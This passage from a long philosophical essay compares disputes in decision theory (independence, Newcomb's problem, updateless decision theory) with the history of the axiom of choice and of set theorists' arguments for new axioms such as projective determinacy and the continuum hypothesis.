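One can also keep both independence and the common preferences by redescribing the prizes. Leaving with nothing after turning down a certain million could count as a worse outcome than leaving with nothing when no certain million was on offer. Pettigrew (2015) argues that orthodox theory can be made to accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. But if redescription is always allowed, independence rules out very little, and the two sides have little left to disagree about.

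### Starting from probability and utility

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, objects that the orthodox approach, which begins with conditions on preferences, gets things backwards. People usually suppose that they have beliefs and desires first and should then prefer acts with higher expected utility. On the standard reading of the theorems, probabilities and utilities are just a way of summarising preferences. A person whose preferences do not match the calculation has then broken no rule, because the calculation used probabilities and utilities that were not hers.

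Easwaran takes probabilities and utilities as given and builds up the preferences that a rational person should have. He starts with a very limited dominance principle, on which one act is better than another if it turns out better whatever happens. He then adds cases in which the person should be indifferent between two acts. For example, suppose one bet on a fair coin pays $10 on heads and $5 on tails, and another pays $4 on heads and $9 on tails. Dominance alone doesn't rank them, because the first pays more on heads and the second pays more on tails. But since the coin is fair, she should be indifferent between the second bet and its mirror image, which pays $9 on heads and $4 on tails. The first bet pays more than the mirror image however the coin lands, so she should prefer the first bet to the second.

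At each stage, Easwaran checks that the new preferences never reverse the old ones. This lets him prove that the preferences are consistent, which the orthodox approach assumes. With some further assumptions, he recovers all the preferences of expected utility theory and adds others where that theory gives no answer. Someone who objects to one step can replace it without starting again, and Easwaran shows that a different choice along the way can allow the Allais preferences.

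Easwaran makes it easier to see what each recommendation depends on, but he doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view. A defender of Allais can still reject the step that leads to expected utility. Easwaran's consistency proofs don't show that she is wrong to, because several ways of continuing from there are consistent.

### What would follow from an act

People can agree about the independence axiom and still disagree about Newcomb's problem. Savage took states to be features of the world that the agent cannot control. If the states are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", taking both boxes has the higher expected utility under his formula, whatever the states' probabilities. If they are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", with probabilities of 99% and 1%, taking one box has the higher expected utility under the same formula.

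A causal theorist will say that the second division is illegitimate because the agent controls whether the forecast is right. The contents of the box are fixed, and she can make the predictor wrong by choosing differently. This is a good reply if control means causal control, but an evidential theorist doubts that causal control is what should matter, so she has no reason to be persuaded.

The theories differ on what to hold fixed when imagining an act. In CDT, the contents of the box stay fixed. In EDT, one's opinion about the contents changes with the act, and in policy-based theories the forecast itself changes, even though it was made in the past.

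Learning more about the world would not obviously help, since followers of all these theories can agree on the physics and on how often the predictor is right. Theorists also have not agreed on a definition of a correct decision theory from which one could prove that any of these suppositions is right.

### Whether the right definition is simple

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, discussed this lack of a definition under his post *Morality Isn't Logical*. The post contrasts moral reasoning with proof in a consistent system, which can never support opposite conclusions. He argues that a person who heard the same moral arguments in a different order or mood might reach entirely different conclusions, and that, for all anyone knows, someone thinking hard about fairness is just taking a random walk.

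In the comments, Dai says that decision theory is in a "non-logical" state too, because without a definition of a correct decision theory, one can't simply apply logic to find it. He adds that the reasoning people use to reach a precise definition differs from the reasoning they can use once they have one. Mathematics is similar in that people have to choose axioms before they can prove anything from them.

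He is nevertheless more hopeful about decision theory than about morality. Decision theorists can at least specify what kind of thing each missing part is and how it connects with the others, so they have some confidence that the whole will work once they fill in the blanks. He also thinks it reasonable to assume that the right definition will be relatively simple, which helps guide the search. Moral philosophers can't rely on that assumption, because human values may well be complex.

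One commenter thought Dai was too gloomy about morality and compared its present state to Greek mathematics before Euclid, when the Pythagoreans split into warring camps over irrational numbers. Others later made that subject precise. Dai answered that he had never claimed careful moral reasoning was impossible, only that nobody knows how to do it yet and that it might turn out to be impossible. When the commenter asked for another subject like that, Dai chose a mathematical one, the question of which sets really exist and whether large cardinals are among them. So for Dai, a question's being mathematical does not guarantee that careful reasoning can answer it.

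Dai's own updateless decision theory is a fair test of the hope that the right decision theory is simple. In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai recalls that the theory at first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems elegantly at once, including Newcomb's problem and cooperation with a psychological twin. One would hope to see this if the right theory were simple and this one were close to it. But the post lists seven remaining problems, most of them "wide open", and Dai is no longer sure that the theory is even on the right track.

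Some of the problems concern values. People seem to care especially about themselves, in a way that an exact copy would not share, and updateless decision theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that agents have no such values. It also treats rival methods of reasoning from the fact of one's own existence as differences in preference, and Dai asks where those preferences come from. This is awkward for his contrast between decision theory and morality, because a decision theory that stays simple by moving hard questions into the agent's values still leaves someone to answer them.

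Other problems arise when agents reason about each other. They may race to commit themselves before they have thought through what the others will do, and Dai says that game theory in general becomes more confusing on this approach. He gives one case in which followers of CDT do better. The prizes are those of the twins' problem, and agents meet at random without being able to tell who follows which theory. Of these agents, 99% follow updateless decision theory and cooperate, while the rest follow CDT and defect. The cooperators average $990,000 and the defectors $991,000. A follower of CDT would not want to switch, so Dai asks why the updateless theory should count as an advance. One commenter replied that being mistaken for someone whose choices are linked to other people's is always an advantage, which explains the result but gives the defector no reason to change.

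The last two problems concern whether the theory can be applied at all. It assumes that an agent has access to its own source code, an assumption humans don't meet. It also lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if the output were different, a drawback that Yudkowsky and Soares concede for functional decision theory.

The right theory may still be simple, since a problem that stays open for years can have a short solution. But Dai has become wary of approaches that seem close to a final answer, because in his experience new problems then appear.

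Another comment under the post suggests that a theory could be simple and still not settle what to do. The commenter was developing a theory of agents who start with the most optimistic hypotheses about what they can achieve and gradually lower their demands. How well these agents do against each other depends partly on their priors, the probabilities they begin with, and no prior is best in every situation. The commenter argued that this is unavoidable because agents with different priors will flourish in different possible worlds. Dai said he would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior were subjective or arbitrary. If it is, two agents could follow the same simple, correct theory without error and still choose differently.

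## The axiom of choice as a precedent for acceptance through use

Mathematicians argued about the axiom of choice for over thirty years and then mostly stopped, although nobody had proved it from anything more basic. It is probably the clearest case of a foundational dispute that died down without a proof. Decision theorists could hope for the same if the causes of that change are also present in their field.

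### Zermelo's proof and the objections to it

Georg Cantor, who founded set theory, wanted to measure infinite sets by counting them. This requires a well-ordering, an order in which every non-empty subset has a first member. In their usual order, the whole numbers are well-ordered but the positive real numbers are not, because none is the smallest. In 1883 Cantor claimed that every set can be well-ordered, and called this a "law of thought". *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (2025) relates that others did not accept the law at once, and that Cantor began to look for a proof. Russell pointed out that nobody had managed to well-order the real numbers. In 1904 Julius König presented an argument that it was impossible, but his argument turned out to be flawed.

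That September, Ernst Zermelo sent David Hilbert a letter with a proof of Cantor's claim. He assumed that one can assign to every non-empty subset of a set M one of its members, which he called its "distinguished" element. The first member of the new order is the distinguished element of M, the second is the distinguished element of what is left after removing the first, and so on.

This seems to require an endless series of steps. Zermelo avoided that by considering every well-ordered subset of M in which each member is the distinguished element of what remains of M after removing the members before it. He showed that of any two such subsets, one is the beginning of the other, so they all fit together into a single longest one. If the longest one left out part of M, adding the distinguished element of that part at the end would make a longer one, which is impossible. So it contains all of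 M.

Some critics attacked the way Zermelo handled sets, but their main target was the assumption at the start, which is the axiom of choice. Émile Borel complained that Zermelo had given no rule for making the choices, and said that arguments which rely on uncountably many arbitrary choices lie outside mathematics. (A set is countable if one can list its members in a sequence, and uncountable otherwise.)

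In *Cinq lettres sur la théorie des ensembles* (1905), letters between four French mathematicians, Hadamard took Zermelo's side. He granted that Zermelo had not shown how to carry out the choices and that perhaps nobody ever would, but he thought that whether a selection exists is a different question from whether one can describe it. He saw no difficulty in Zermelo's choices because they do not depend on each other, though he would not allow a series of choices to continue past infinity if each depended on the ones before.

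Henri Lebesgue thought that one cannot prove a mathematical object exists without defining it. He said that making infinitely many choices has to mean giving a law that determines them, because no one lives long enough to write them down one by one, and Zermelo had no such law. René Baire went further. He held that being given a set does not mean being given all its subsets, so he saw no meaning in the idea of making a choice in every subset. He agreed that Zermelo's assumption involved no contradiction, but he did not think this proved that every set can be well-ordered.

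Hadamard concluded that two conceptions of mathematics were in conflict. He saw no reason to change his own and did not claim to impose it on anyone. His best argument was that mathematics had made its essential progress by admitting notions that earlier mathematicians had excluded because they could not describe them. Bernhard Riemann's opponents, for example, had insisted that every function must have a formula. This argument is a reason not to reject the axiom merely because it is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show which indescribable things to admit next. The four men understood each other well by this point but still disagreed.

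### What the critics had been assuming

Zermelo answered his critics in 1908, and in the same year published the first system of axioms for set theory. Moore (1978), in *The origins of Zermelo's axiomatization of set theory*, argues that he axiomatized set theory mainly to protect the axiom of choice, and only secondarily because of paradoxes like Russell's. Zermelo restated the axiom without mentioning choice. In the new version, if a set divides into non-empty parts that do not overlap, it has a subset that shares exactly one member with each part.

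Zermelo also argued that mathematics needs the axiom. Giuseppe Peano had objected that it did not follow from his own list of basic principles. Zermelo replied that one can only draw up such a list by examining how mathematicians reason, and that anyone who did so would find this principle in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo’s Axiomatization of Set Theory* (2013) reports that he listed seven problems that he thought nobody could deal with without the axiom. He said that banning it would be like forbidding further work on parallel lines because Euclid's axiom about them had turned out to be unprovable.

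Zermelo also argued that his critics used the axiom themselves, according to MacTutor's *Ernst Friedrich Ferdinand Zermelo*. One such critic was Lebesgue, whose theory of measure gives a length to very complicated sets of real numbers. The theory relies on the principle that when countably many non-overlapping sets are combined, their lengths add up. *A positive function with vanishing Lebesgue integral in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory* (2017) explains why this principle needs a weak form of choice. A countable set can usually be listed in many different ways, so merging infinitely many countable sets into a single list requires picking a way to list each one. Without an axiom that permits this, it is consistent to suppose that the whole real line consists of countably many countable sets. Each of them has length zero, so if lengths always added up, the line would have length zero too.

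Lebesgue had partly seen the problem in 1905. He admitted in his letter that he had often used the word "existence" more loosely than he was now recommending, and said he no longer trusted the usual proof that every infinite set contains a countable one. Hadamard told Borel that one of his important arguments relied on correspondences that Borel could not describe.

This was embarrassing for the critics, but it did not show that they were wrong about Zermelo's theorem. Classical analysis needs only choices made one after another, which a weaker axiom called dependent choice permits. One could accept that axiom, keep Lebesgue's theory and still refuse to well-order the real numbers. But it was difficult to explain why one should accept these choices and no others, because Lebesgue and Hadamard agreed that choosing without a law was no less problematic when there were only countably many choices.

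### Strange consequences and proofs of safety

The axiom's best-known strange consequence, the division of one ball into two of the same size, comes from a 1924 paper by Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski. Raphael Robinson later showed that five pieces are enough. A similar method can take apart a ball the size of the sun and reassemble it as one the size of a pea.

The main step uses two rotations of the ball's surface, a and b, chosen so that no sequence of turns by a, b and their reverses puts every point back where it began unless all the turns cancel out. Two points belong to the same family if some sequence of turns takes one to the other. The axiom of choice supplies one starting point in each family. Exactly one sequence without cancelling turns leads from that starting point to each other point in the family, except for some points on the axes of the rotations, which need separate treatment.

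The points now fall into four pieces, according to whether the last turn in each point's sequence is a, a reversed, b or b reversed. Turning the second piece by a cancels the last turn in each of its sequences, so the piece now covers every point whose sequence does not end in a. Together with the first piece, it makes up the entire surface. The other two pieces make up a second surface in the same way.

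This would be impossible if every piece had a volume, because rotating a piece does not change its volume. The theorem therefore conflicts with the belief that every set of points has a volume, and most mathematicians gave up that belief and kept the axiom.

Gödel removed the fear that the axiom of choice might introduce a contradiction. In the late 1930s he proved that if ZF is consistent, it remains consistent when the axiom is added. He described a restricted universe of sets, built in stages by adding only the sets that a formula can define from those already present. All the ZF axioms hold in this universe, and so does the axiom of choice, because one can put the definitions in order and always pick the member whose definition comes first. In a sense this gave the French critics the rule they wanted, but only for a universe in which every set has a definition, and only by taking an infinite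 series of stages for granted.

It took longer to show that the other axioms do not imply choice. In 1922 Abraham Fraenkel had made something like Russell's example of the socks precise. His universe contains infinitely many pairs of objects, and nothing distinguishes the two members of a pair. He admitted a set only if, for all but finitely many pairs, swapping the pair's members leaves the set unchanged. A function that picks one member from every pair fails this test, since swapping the members of any pair changes what it picks. So his universe contains the pairs but no choice function for them. Fraenkel's objects were not sets, however, and Cohen did not prove the corresponding result for ordinary sets until 1963.

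In 1970, Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which the full axiom of choice fails, but dependent choice holds and every set of real numbers is Lebesgue measurable. His construction assumes that the existence of an inaccessible cardinal is consistent with ZFC. Most of classical analysis still works in this model, and the Banach–Tarski paradox does not arise. Doubters now had a serious alternative to the full axiom, but few mathematicians adopted it.

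### Why most mathematicians accepted the axiom

In his book *The Axiom of Choice*, the logician John Bell writes that most mathematicians came to accept the axiom, "if only on pragmatic grounds", for two reasons. Many important theorems could not be proved without it, and Gödel had shown that if the other axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain consistent when it is added.

Judging by the dates, mathematicians found the axiom useful before Gödel published his proof. Therrien's *The Axiom of Choice and the Road Paved by Sierpiński* describes how the Polish mathematician Wacław Sierpiński revived the debate in 1916 by studying what follows from the axiom and which proofs need it, paying little attention to whether it was legitimate. By 1926 Hilbert considered the axiom indispensable. In 1935 Max Zorn published the version that algebraists now know as Zorn's lemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia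 of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* relates that he hoped to spare them cumbersome arguments with well-orderings, and that colleagues in Hamburg had quickly taken it up. Lebesgue himself wrote in 1941 that "things are no longer in the same place", that Sierpiński and the Polish school had brought about a revolution, and that some mathematicians had used the axiom fruitfully.

The axiom was useful because mathematicians could not prove some of the theorems they wanted without it. For example, given ZF, the axiom of choice is equivalent to the theorem that every vector space has a basis, a set of vectors from which one can build all the others in exactly one way. An algebraist who wants the theorem for all vector spaces therefore has to accept the axiom. Bell counts more than 200 statements equivalent to the axiom.

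Gödel's proof cannot have started this process, but it probably helped end the argument over the axiom. Moore (1982), in *Zermelo's Axiom of Choice*, calls the years from 1940 to 1963 "A Period of Stability". Habit must have helped too, since students can learn Zorn's lemma as a technique in algebra without hearing that anyone ever objected to it. Ash and Clarke-Doane note that Cohen thought people's attitudes to foundations owed much to their training and environment. This may explain why the axiom stayed accepted, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe the axiom.

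Sierpiński's work also made the axiom easier for doubters to tolerate, because mathematicians learned to mark which theorems depend on it and how much of it each one needs. The theorem that every vector space has a basis needs the full axiom, while the theorem that every field has an algebraic closure needs less. Dependent choice is also weaker than the full axiom. Some authors state their assumptions at the start. Taylor says in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* that his main development will use neither the axiom of choice nor the law of excluded middle, the principle that every proposition is either true or false. A doubter can accept a marked theorem as a claim about what follows if the axiom holds.

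### What remains in dispute

Constructivists have a further objection, which concerns the law of excluded middle. In 1975 Radu Diaconescu proved that if one adds the axiom of choice to a set theory with constructive logic, the law follows. Take any proposition P, such as the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and define two sets:

- U contains 0, and also contains 1 if P is true.
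- V contains 1, and also contains 0 if P is true.

Neither set is empty, so the axiom supplies a function that picks a member from each. If it picks 1 from U, then P is true, because 1 is in U only if P is true. Likewise, if it picks 0 from V, then P is true, because 0 is in V only if P is true. Otherwise it picks 0 from U and 1 from V, and P is false. If P were true, U and V would have the same members and so be the same set, and a function cannot pick two different members from one set. So P is either true or false.

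Most mathematicians find this harmless because they already believed it. But a constructivist will not assert that P is either true or false without a way to find out which, and nobody has one for this claim about primes. In her view, the axiom therefore implies something that nobody is in a position to assert.

Even so, the constructivists Errett Bishop and Per Martin-Löf accept a version of the axiom. In constructive mathematics, saying that for every x there is a suitable y means that one has a method for getting from x to y, and that method is already a choice function. Diaconescu's argument fails for this version because the method may give different results for different descriptions of the same set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of counting the words in a description. "Human being" has two words and "rational featherless biped" has three, though both are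 meant to describe the same creatures. In *One hundred years of Zermelo’s axiom of choice* (2009), Martin-Löf investigates how the constructive principle relates to Zermelo's. The two camps therefore disagree partly about what the axiom means.

Some mathematicians use Zermelo's version of the axiom of choice without believing it. Ash and Clarke-Doane quote the mathematician Pierre Cartier, who recalled that his colleague Pierre Deligne used the axiom for convenience but admitted not believing in it. Mathematicians have agreed to accept proofs that use the axiom without settling whether it is true.

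### Whether the same causes work in decision theory

The independence condition on preferences has a somewhat similar history. Many people find it obvious at first sight, a very useful theory relies on it, and it has an awkward consequence in the Allais problem. The economists whom Dekel and Lipman describe can use it to predict behaviour without believing that reason requires it, an attitude much like Deligne's to the axiom of choice. Buchak's theory would then correspond to working with a weaker axiom, since it drops the condition and keeps much of the rest of the theory.

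But usefulness supports the independence condition less strongly than it supported the axiom of choice. Algebraists could not prove their general theorem about bases without the axiom, whereas Buchak proves a representation theorem without the independence condition. Giving up the condition mainly makes the theory less simple. Simplicity might be reason enough to keep the condition as a working assumption, but it is a weak reason to call someone irrational for preferring A to B and C to D.

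Usefulness does even less to decide between CDT and EDT. Joyce's theorem can serve as a foundation for both, and in most ordinary problems they lead to the same choices. Zermelo could show that his critics needed his axiom for work they valued. To do the same, an evidential theorist would have to show that causal theorists rely on evidential reasoning in arguments they want to keep, and a causal theorist would have to show the reverse.

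A proof of safety for a decision theory would also have to differ from one in set theory, where the danger was a contradiction. Hardly anyone suspects CDT or EDT of being inconsistent. The worry is that a rule will make its followers worse off. A guarantee like Gödel's might say that anyone who loses by following one theory would also have lost by following its rival. Newcomb's problem makes it hard to see how either theory could have such a guarantee. Followers of CDT usually find the opaque box empty, while followers of EDT always leave $1,000 behind. Defenders of each theory count only the other theory's loss as a fault, so they would not agree on what the guarantee should cover.

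For the independence condition, Briggs's argument about plans that turn out worse in every state comes closer to an argument from safety. But it persuades only those who think the better plan was really available, whereas Gödel's result persuaded people on all sides.

Habit could make one decision theory standard. Most specialists favour taking both boxes, and if they teach their students to do the same, the dispute might fade in a generation or two. But that would give outsiders no more reason to think that taking both boxes is right.

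### Marking assumptions in decision theory

Decision theorists could adopt the practice of marking more easily, and Easwaran has already done something like it by building up the theory of rational preference one assumption at a time. Each recommendation would carry a note of what it depends on:

| Recommendation | Disputed assumption | Does it need the independence condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | When comparing the acts, hold fixed whatever they do not cause | No |
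| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | Treat the act as evidence about what is in the box | No |
| Leave the $1,000 when both boxes are visibly full | Evaluate the whole policy, or the output of the decision procedure | No |
| Prefer D to C if one prefers A to B in the Allais problem | The independence condition | Yes |

The last column is less obvious than it looks, since the usual argument for one box compares expected values, and expected utility theory includes the independence condition. One can check whether the argument really needs it by replacing expected utility with Buchak's formula. Take the cautious person with r(p) = p², let dollars measure utility, and use the evidential probabilities:

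- one box: 0 + 0.99² × $1,000,000 = $980,100
- two boxes: $1,000 + 0.01² × $1,000,000 = $1,100

She still takes one box. If she uses a causal probability p that the box is full, the values are:

- one box: p² × $1,000,000
- two boxes: $1,000 + p² × $1,000,000

Now she takes both boxes, whatever p is. So a person can reject the independence condition and give either answer to Newcomb's problem. It also doesn't matter in the Allais problem whether she follows CDT or EDT, because choosing a gamble is no evidence about which ticket somebody will draw. The two disputes are separate, so an argument that settled one could leave the other unsettled.

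### Why the axiom's opponents could agree to differ

Mathematicians could more easily leave their dispute unresolved because the axiom of choice makes no difference to arithmetic. ZF proves every statement about the whole numbers that ZFC proves, and Gödel's restricted universe explains why. Suppose somebody uses the axiom to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The theorem is true in Gödel's universe because all the axioms of ZFC hold there. That universe has the same whole numbers as the full one, with the same sums and products, so the theorem is also true in the full universe. This argument needs only ZF, so it turns the original proof into one that does not assume choice.

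The same reasoning covers whether a given computer program ever stops, and any other question that one can restate in terms of whole numbers. Someone who believes the axiom and someone who doubts it can therefore share every calculation. They disagree only about infinite sets, such as the pieces in Banach and Tarski's division of a ball, which nobody needs to make in practice. A constructivist may have further objections, since ZF uses classical logic.

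Causal and evidential decision theorists also accept each other's calculations, but they are calculating what to do. A person facing Newcomb's two boxes can correctly say that taking one box is better according to EDT and taking both is better according to CDT. She has then stated her assumptions as carefully as a mathematician who notes that a proof uses the axiom of choice, but she still has to decide whether to take the $1,000.

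People have to take a side on the independence condition less often, because it only rules out certain combinations of preferences. Someone offered just A and B can pick either without violating it, and so can someone offered just C and D. By contrast, followers of CDT and EDT choose differently in a single encounter with Newcomb's predictor.

Decision theory has a limited counterpart to the agreement about arithmetic. If acts give no evidence about the state of the world beyond what they cause, then P(S | A) equals P(S | do(A)), and CDT and EDT assign every act the same value. This is probably true of most everyday decisions, so the two camps can disagree for years with little practical consequence for either. How much the disagreement matters depends on how often an agent deals with good predictors or close copies of itself.

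## How set theorists argue for new axioms

Mathematicians accepted the axiom of choice mostly because they needed it. Some set theorists hope to find better grounds for the axioms they propose today. They argue that a large enough body of theorems can provide a reason to believe a new axiom, even though nobody can prove it from the old ones. If they are right, someone might find theorems that favour CDT or one of its rivals.

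### Gödel's programme

Gödel believed that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, and that if ZFC could not settle which, mathematicians should look for new axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2013) explains the two ways he thought such axioms could be supported.

Set theorists argue for new axioms in two ways. One is to draw out what is already in the idea of a set. On the usual picture, sets form in stages, and each stage contains all the sets whose members come from earlier stages. Some of the smaller large cardinal axioms assert that the stages go on further than ZFC guarantees, and Gödel thought that these axioms "only unfold the content of the concept of set". The other way, called extrinsic justification, is to argue from an axiom's consequences. Gödel imagined axioms with so many verifiable consequences, and so much power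 to solve problems, that mathematicians would have to accept them whether or not the concept of set required them.

There is no obvious way to verify a claim about infinite sets. In his encyclopedia entry, Koellner relies on comparisons between claims rather than on self-evidence, because the claims that all mathematicians find self-evident may amount to little more than a very weak arithmetic. People who disagree about whether a claim is obvious can often agree that it is more obvious than some other claim. One of his examples is a game in which Hercules cuts heads off a hydra that keeps growing new ones. Hercules always wins eventually, but people who try a simulation are amazed to hear this. The proof relies on the claim that nobody can count down for ever through a certain infinite ordering, which people who understand the ordering tend to accept without looking for a proof.

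On Koellner's account, an axiom gains support if it implies claims that seem plausible on their own. It gains more if no rival axiom implies the same claims, or if other plausible claims imply the axiom. Any of these claims might be false, but he thinks enough connections between them can make a strong case for the axiom.

### Games that go on for ever

His best example comes from the study of definable sets of real numbers, which Borel, Baire and Lebesgue began. Their successors concentrated on the projective sets. One builds these by starting with simple regions of a space with any number of dimensions, then repeatedly taking everything outside a set or projecting the set onto a space with one fewer dimension.

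Mathematicians wanted to know whether every projective set has a length, in Lebesgue's sense, and whether every uncountable projective set has as many members as the whole real line. They made progress for nearly 40 years but got stuck in the late 1930s. They got stuck because ZFC cannot answer these questions, as the methods of Gödel and Cohen eventually showed.

One of the axioms that can settle them is about games. Let A be a set of infinite sequences of whole numbers. Two players take turns naming whole numbers forever. The first player wins if the resulting sequence is in A, and otherwise the second player wins. A winning strategy is a rule for choosing a number at each turn that guarantees a win however the opponent plays.

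If the game had to end after a fixed number of turns, one player would always have a winning strategy. If the first player could not force a win, the second could always reply so that the first still could not, and would therefore win when the game ended. This argument fails for infinite games, because a player can avoid a lost position at every turn and still lose. In 1962 Jan Mycielski and Hugo Steinhaus proposed the axiom of determinacy, which says that one player has a winning strategy whatever A is. It contradicts the axiom of choice, so set theorists turned to weaker versions. One of these, projective determinacy, restricts this to cases where A is a projective set, and is compatible with choice as far as anyone knows.

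Morton Davis's variant of the game shows how determinacy can answer a question about size. Let A be a set of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. At each turn the first player names a finite, possibly empty, string of digits, and the second player adds a single digit. The first player again wins if the whole sequence is in A.

If the first player has a winning strategy, each different series of digits from the second player leads to a different member of A, so A has as many members as there are real numbers. Now suppose the second player has a winning strategy, and let x be any member of A. The game must have some position that agrees with x so far, but after which the strategy adds the wrong digit whenever the first player continues along x. Otherwise the first player could steer the game to x and win. This position determines the rest of x, because each further digit is the opposite of the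 one the strategy would add. There are only countably many positions, so A is countable.

If projective determinacy is true, no projective set has a size between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, and every projective set has a well-defined length. Mathematicians prove these two results using different games.

In the late 1960s, Solovay conjectured that large cardinal axioms imply determinacy for definable sets. Martin, John Steel and Woodin proved this in work that began in 1984. The cardinals they used, now called Woodin cardinals, are far larger than inaccessible ones, and their connection to games about whole numbers is surprising. neugierde's reference page *Axiom of determinacy* also reports a connection in the other direction, Woodin's result that the full axiom of determinacy is consistent with ZF exactly when infinitely many Woodin cardinals are consistent with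 ZFC.

Set theorists have since reached projective determinacy from other starting points. Steel derived it from the proper forcing axiom, which people had adopted for other purposes and which implies that the continuum hypothesis is false. Woodin derived it from an assumption that contradicts the proper forcing axiom. A claim that people reach from incompatible assumptions is harder to dismiss as a product of one group's taste.

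The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* reports that large cardinals also appear to answer all the major known questions at this level, and that Cohen's method can no longer produce undecided questions there.

### The case for fewer sets

The axiom of constructibility, written V = L, settles the same questions differently. Under this axiom, every set belongs to L, Gödel's restricted universe of definable sets. The axiom implies the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. It also implies that some projective set has no length, which contradicts projective determinacy.

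In *Strong Axioms of Infinity and the search for V*, Woodin (2022) grants that V = L gives a concise picture of the universe of sets, which ZFC does not. He rejects V = L because it limits which large cardinals can exist, "and so the axiom is false". Someone like Devlin, who favoured V = L, could fairly reply that this assumes what Woodin needs to show, since one can believe in sets without believing that as many exist as possible.

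A better argument for large cardinals is that accepting them doesn't mean giving up the theorems that follow from V = L. L is still part of the larger universe, so believers in large cardinals can read each of these theorems as a theorem about L. But someone who accepts V = L can similarly study structures in which the large cardinal axioms hold, and use them in proofs, while denying that the cardinals themselves exist.

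The argument for determinacy is therefore most persuasive to people who already expect definable sets to behave well. That expectation is reasonable, since the pieces in Banach and Tarski's division of the ball came from arbitrary choices, which one might blame for the paradox. But someone without that expectation can accept all the theorems about determinacy and treat them as evidence against large cardinals.

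### Where the programme stalls

Gödel proposed the continuum hypothesis as the test of his programme, but large cardinal axioms do not settle it. Cohen's method of forcing extends a model of set theory by adding new sets. Adding many real numbers can make the hypothesis false, and adding a function that pairs off the real numbers with the members of the smallest uncountable set makes it true. Both changes are small compared with a large cardinal, and Azriel Levy and Solovay showed that such changes leave the large cardinals above them intact. A standard large cardinal axiom that is consistent with ZFC is therefore consistent with either answer.

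Woodin tried to go further. He thought large cardinals had succeeded because they prevented forcing from changing the answers to a whole class of questions, and he looked for an axiom that would do the same for the part of the universe in which one can first state the continuum hypothesis. Assuming that there are enough large cardinals and that a certain conjecture in logic is true, he proved that such axioms exist and that they all imply the continuum hypothesis is false.

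The most notable candidate is the axiom (∗), pronounced "star". Roughly, the axiom is that if forcing could make a statement of a certain form true in a particular part of the universe of sets, the statement is already true there. It implies that exactly one infinite size lies between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the real numbers.

The argument was impressive, but it depended on an unproved conjecture. Koellner and Woodin also showed in 2009 that if one axiom of this kind exists, there is another that disagrees with it. All such axioms reject the continuum hypothesis, so they disagree only about other questions. Even so, requiring that forcing be unable to change a theory's answers was not enough to single out one theory.

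Woodin later changed his mind and now argues for the continuum hypothesis, based on a universe he calls Ultimate L. He hopes it will combine the clarity of L with all the large cardinals that L excludes. Set theorists had already built larger versions of L, but each allowed some large cardinals and excluded bigger ones, so Woodin thought there could never be a final version. He then found that a version that allowed one particular large cardinal, called a supercompact, would allow the bigger ones too. The continuum hypothesis would be true in Ultimate L, but the argument is incomplete because nobody has shown that a universe with all the properties he wants exists.

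Meanwhile, his earlier argument has become stronger. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that (∗) follows from a version of Martin's Maximum, an axiom which says roughly that the universe already contains many of the objects that forcing could add. Their theorem showed that two axioms with different origins fit together, which is the kind of evidence Koellner values in the case of determinacy. It did not supply a new answer to the continuum hypothesis, because Martin's Maximum was already known to imply that the hypothesis is false. Both axioms express the idea that the universe is as full as possible, but someone who prefers an orderly universe like Ultimate L has no obvious reason to accept that idea.

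Ultimate L also faces a newer difficulty. Set theorists expect large cardinal axioms to fall into a single order of strength, and adding a weaker axiom to a much stronger one should make little difference. In 2024 Juan Aguilera, Joan Bagaria and Philipp Lücke introduced exacting cardinals and a stronger kind, ultraexacting cardinals, which do not behave this way. Ultraexacting cardinals are consistent with ZFC if I0, one of the strongest axioms set theorists study, is consistent with it. A measurable cardinal is normally far weaker than I0, but if there is an ultraexacting cardinal below a measurable one, then I0 is consistent, and a good deal more follows.

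They also proved that if ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible cardinal, another very large kind, then one of Woodin's conjectures about Ultimate L is false. That would badly weaken his case for the continuum hypothesis, though it would not refute the hypothesis itself. ZFC cannot prove that this combination is consistent, so people will have to judge how far to trust that it is.

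Woodin knew the relevant mathematics as well as anyone, and he has defended both answers. He changed his mind in response to new mathematics, as an expert should, so his reversal does not show that there is no answer. But it suggests that a mathematician can find a case of this kind persuasive and later abandon it without finding a mistake in any proof.

### A different history of calculus

*How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (Hamkins 2024) raises a more general worry about extrinsic justification. Joel David Hamkins, a set theorist, argues that mathematicians could easily have adopted the continuum hypothesis as an axiom if they had made some discoveries in a different order. He thinks that there are many universes of sets, and that mathematicians now know too much about both those where the hypothesis is true and those where it is false for a new axiom to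 settle it.

Newton and Leibniz developed calculus using infinitesimals, quantities greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Critics said this made no sense, and mathematicians later rebuilt the subject without them. Hamkins imagines a slightly clearer Leibniz, who might have said that infinitesimals belong to a second, larger number system, now called the hyperreals, which obeys the same laws as the real numbers and fills every gap between them. Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that one can do calculus rigorously this way.

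In this imaginary history, the hyperreals become as familiar as the real numbers. Around 1900, mathematicians want a precise description that picks out the hyperreals uniquely, as they have for the real numbers. The continuum hypothesis lets them have one, because it implies that exactly one number system of the right kind has the smallest possible number of members, and all the usual constructions lead to it. Without the hypothesis, there are several systems of that size with different structures. An imaginary Zermelo would therefore list the continuum hypothesis among his axioms because calculus seemed to need it. When someone later discovered models in which it is false, mathematicians would regard them as curiosities, much as many now regard models without the axiom of choice.

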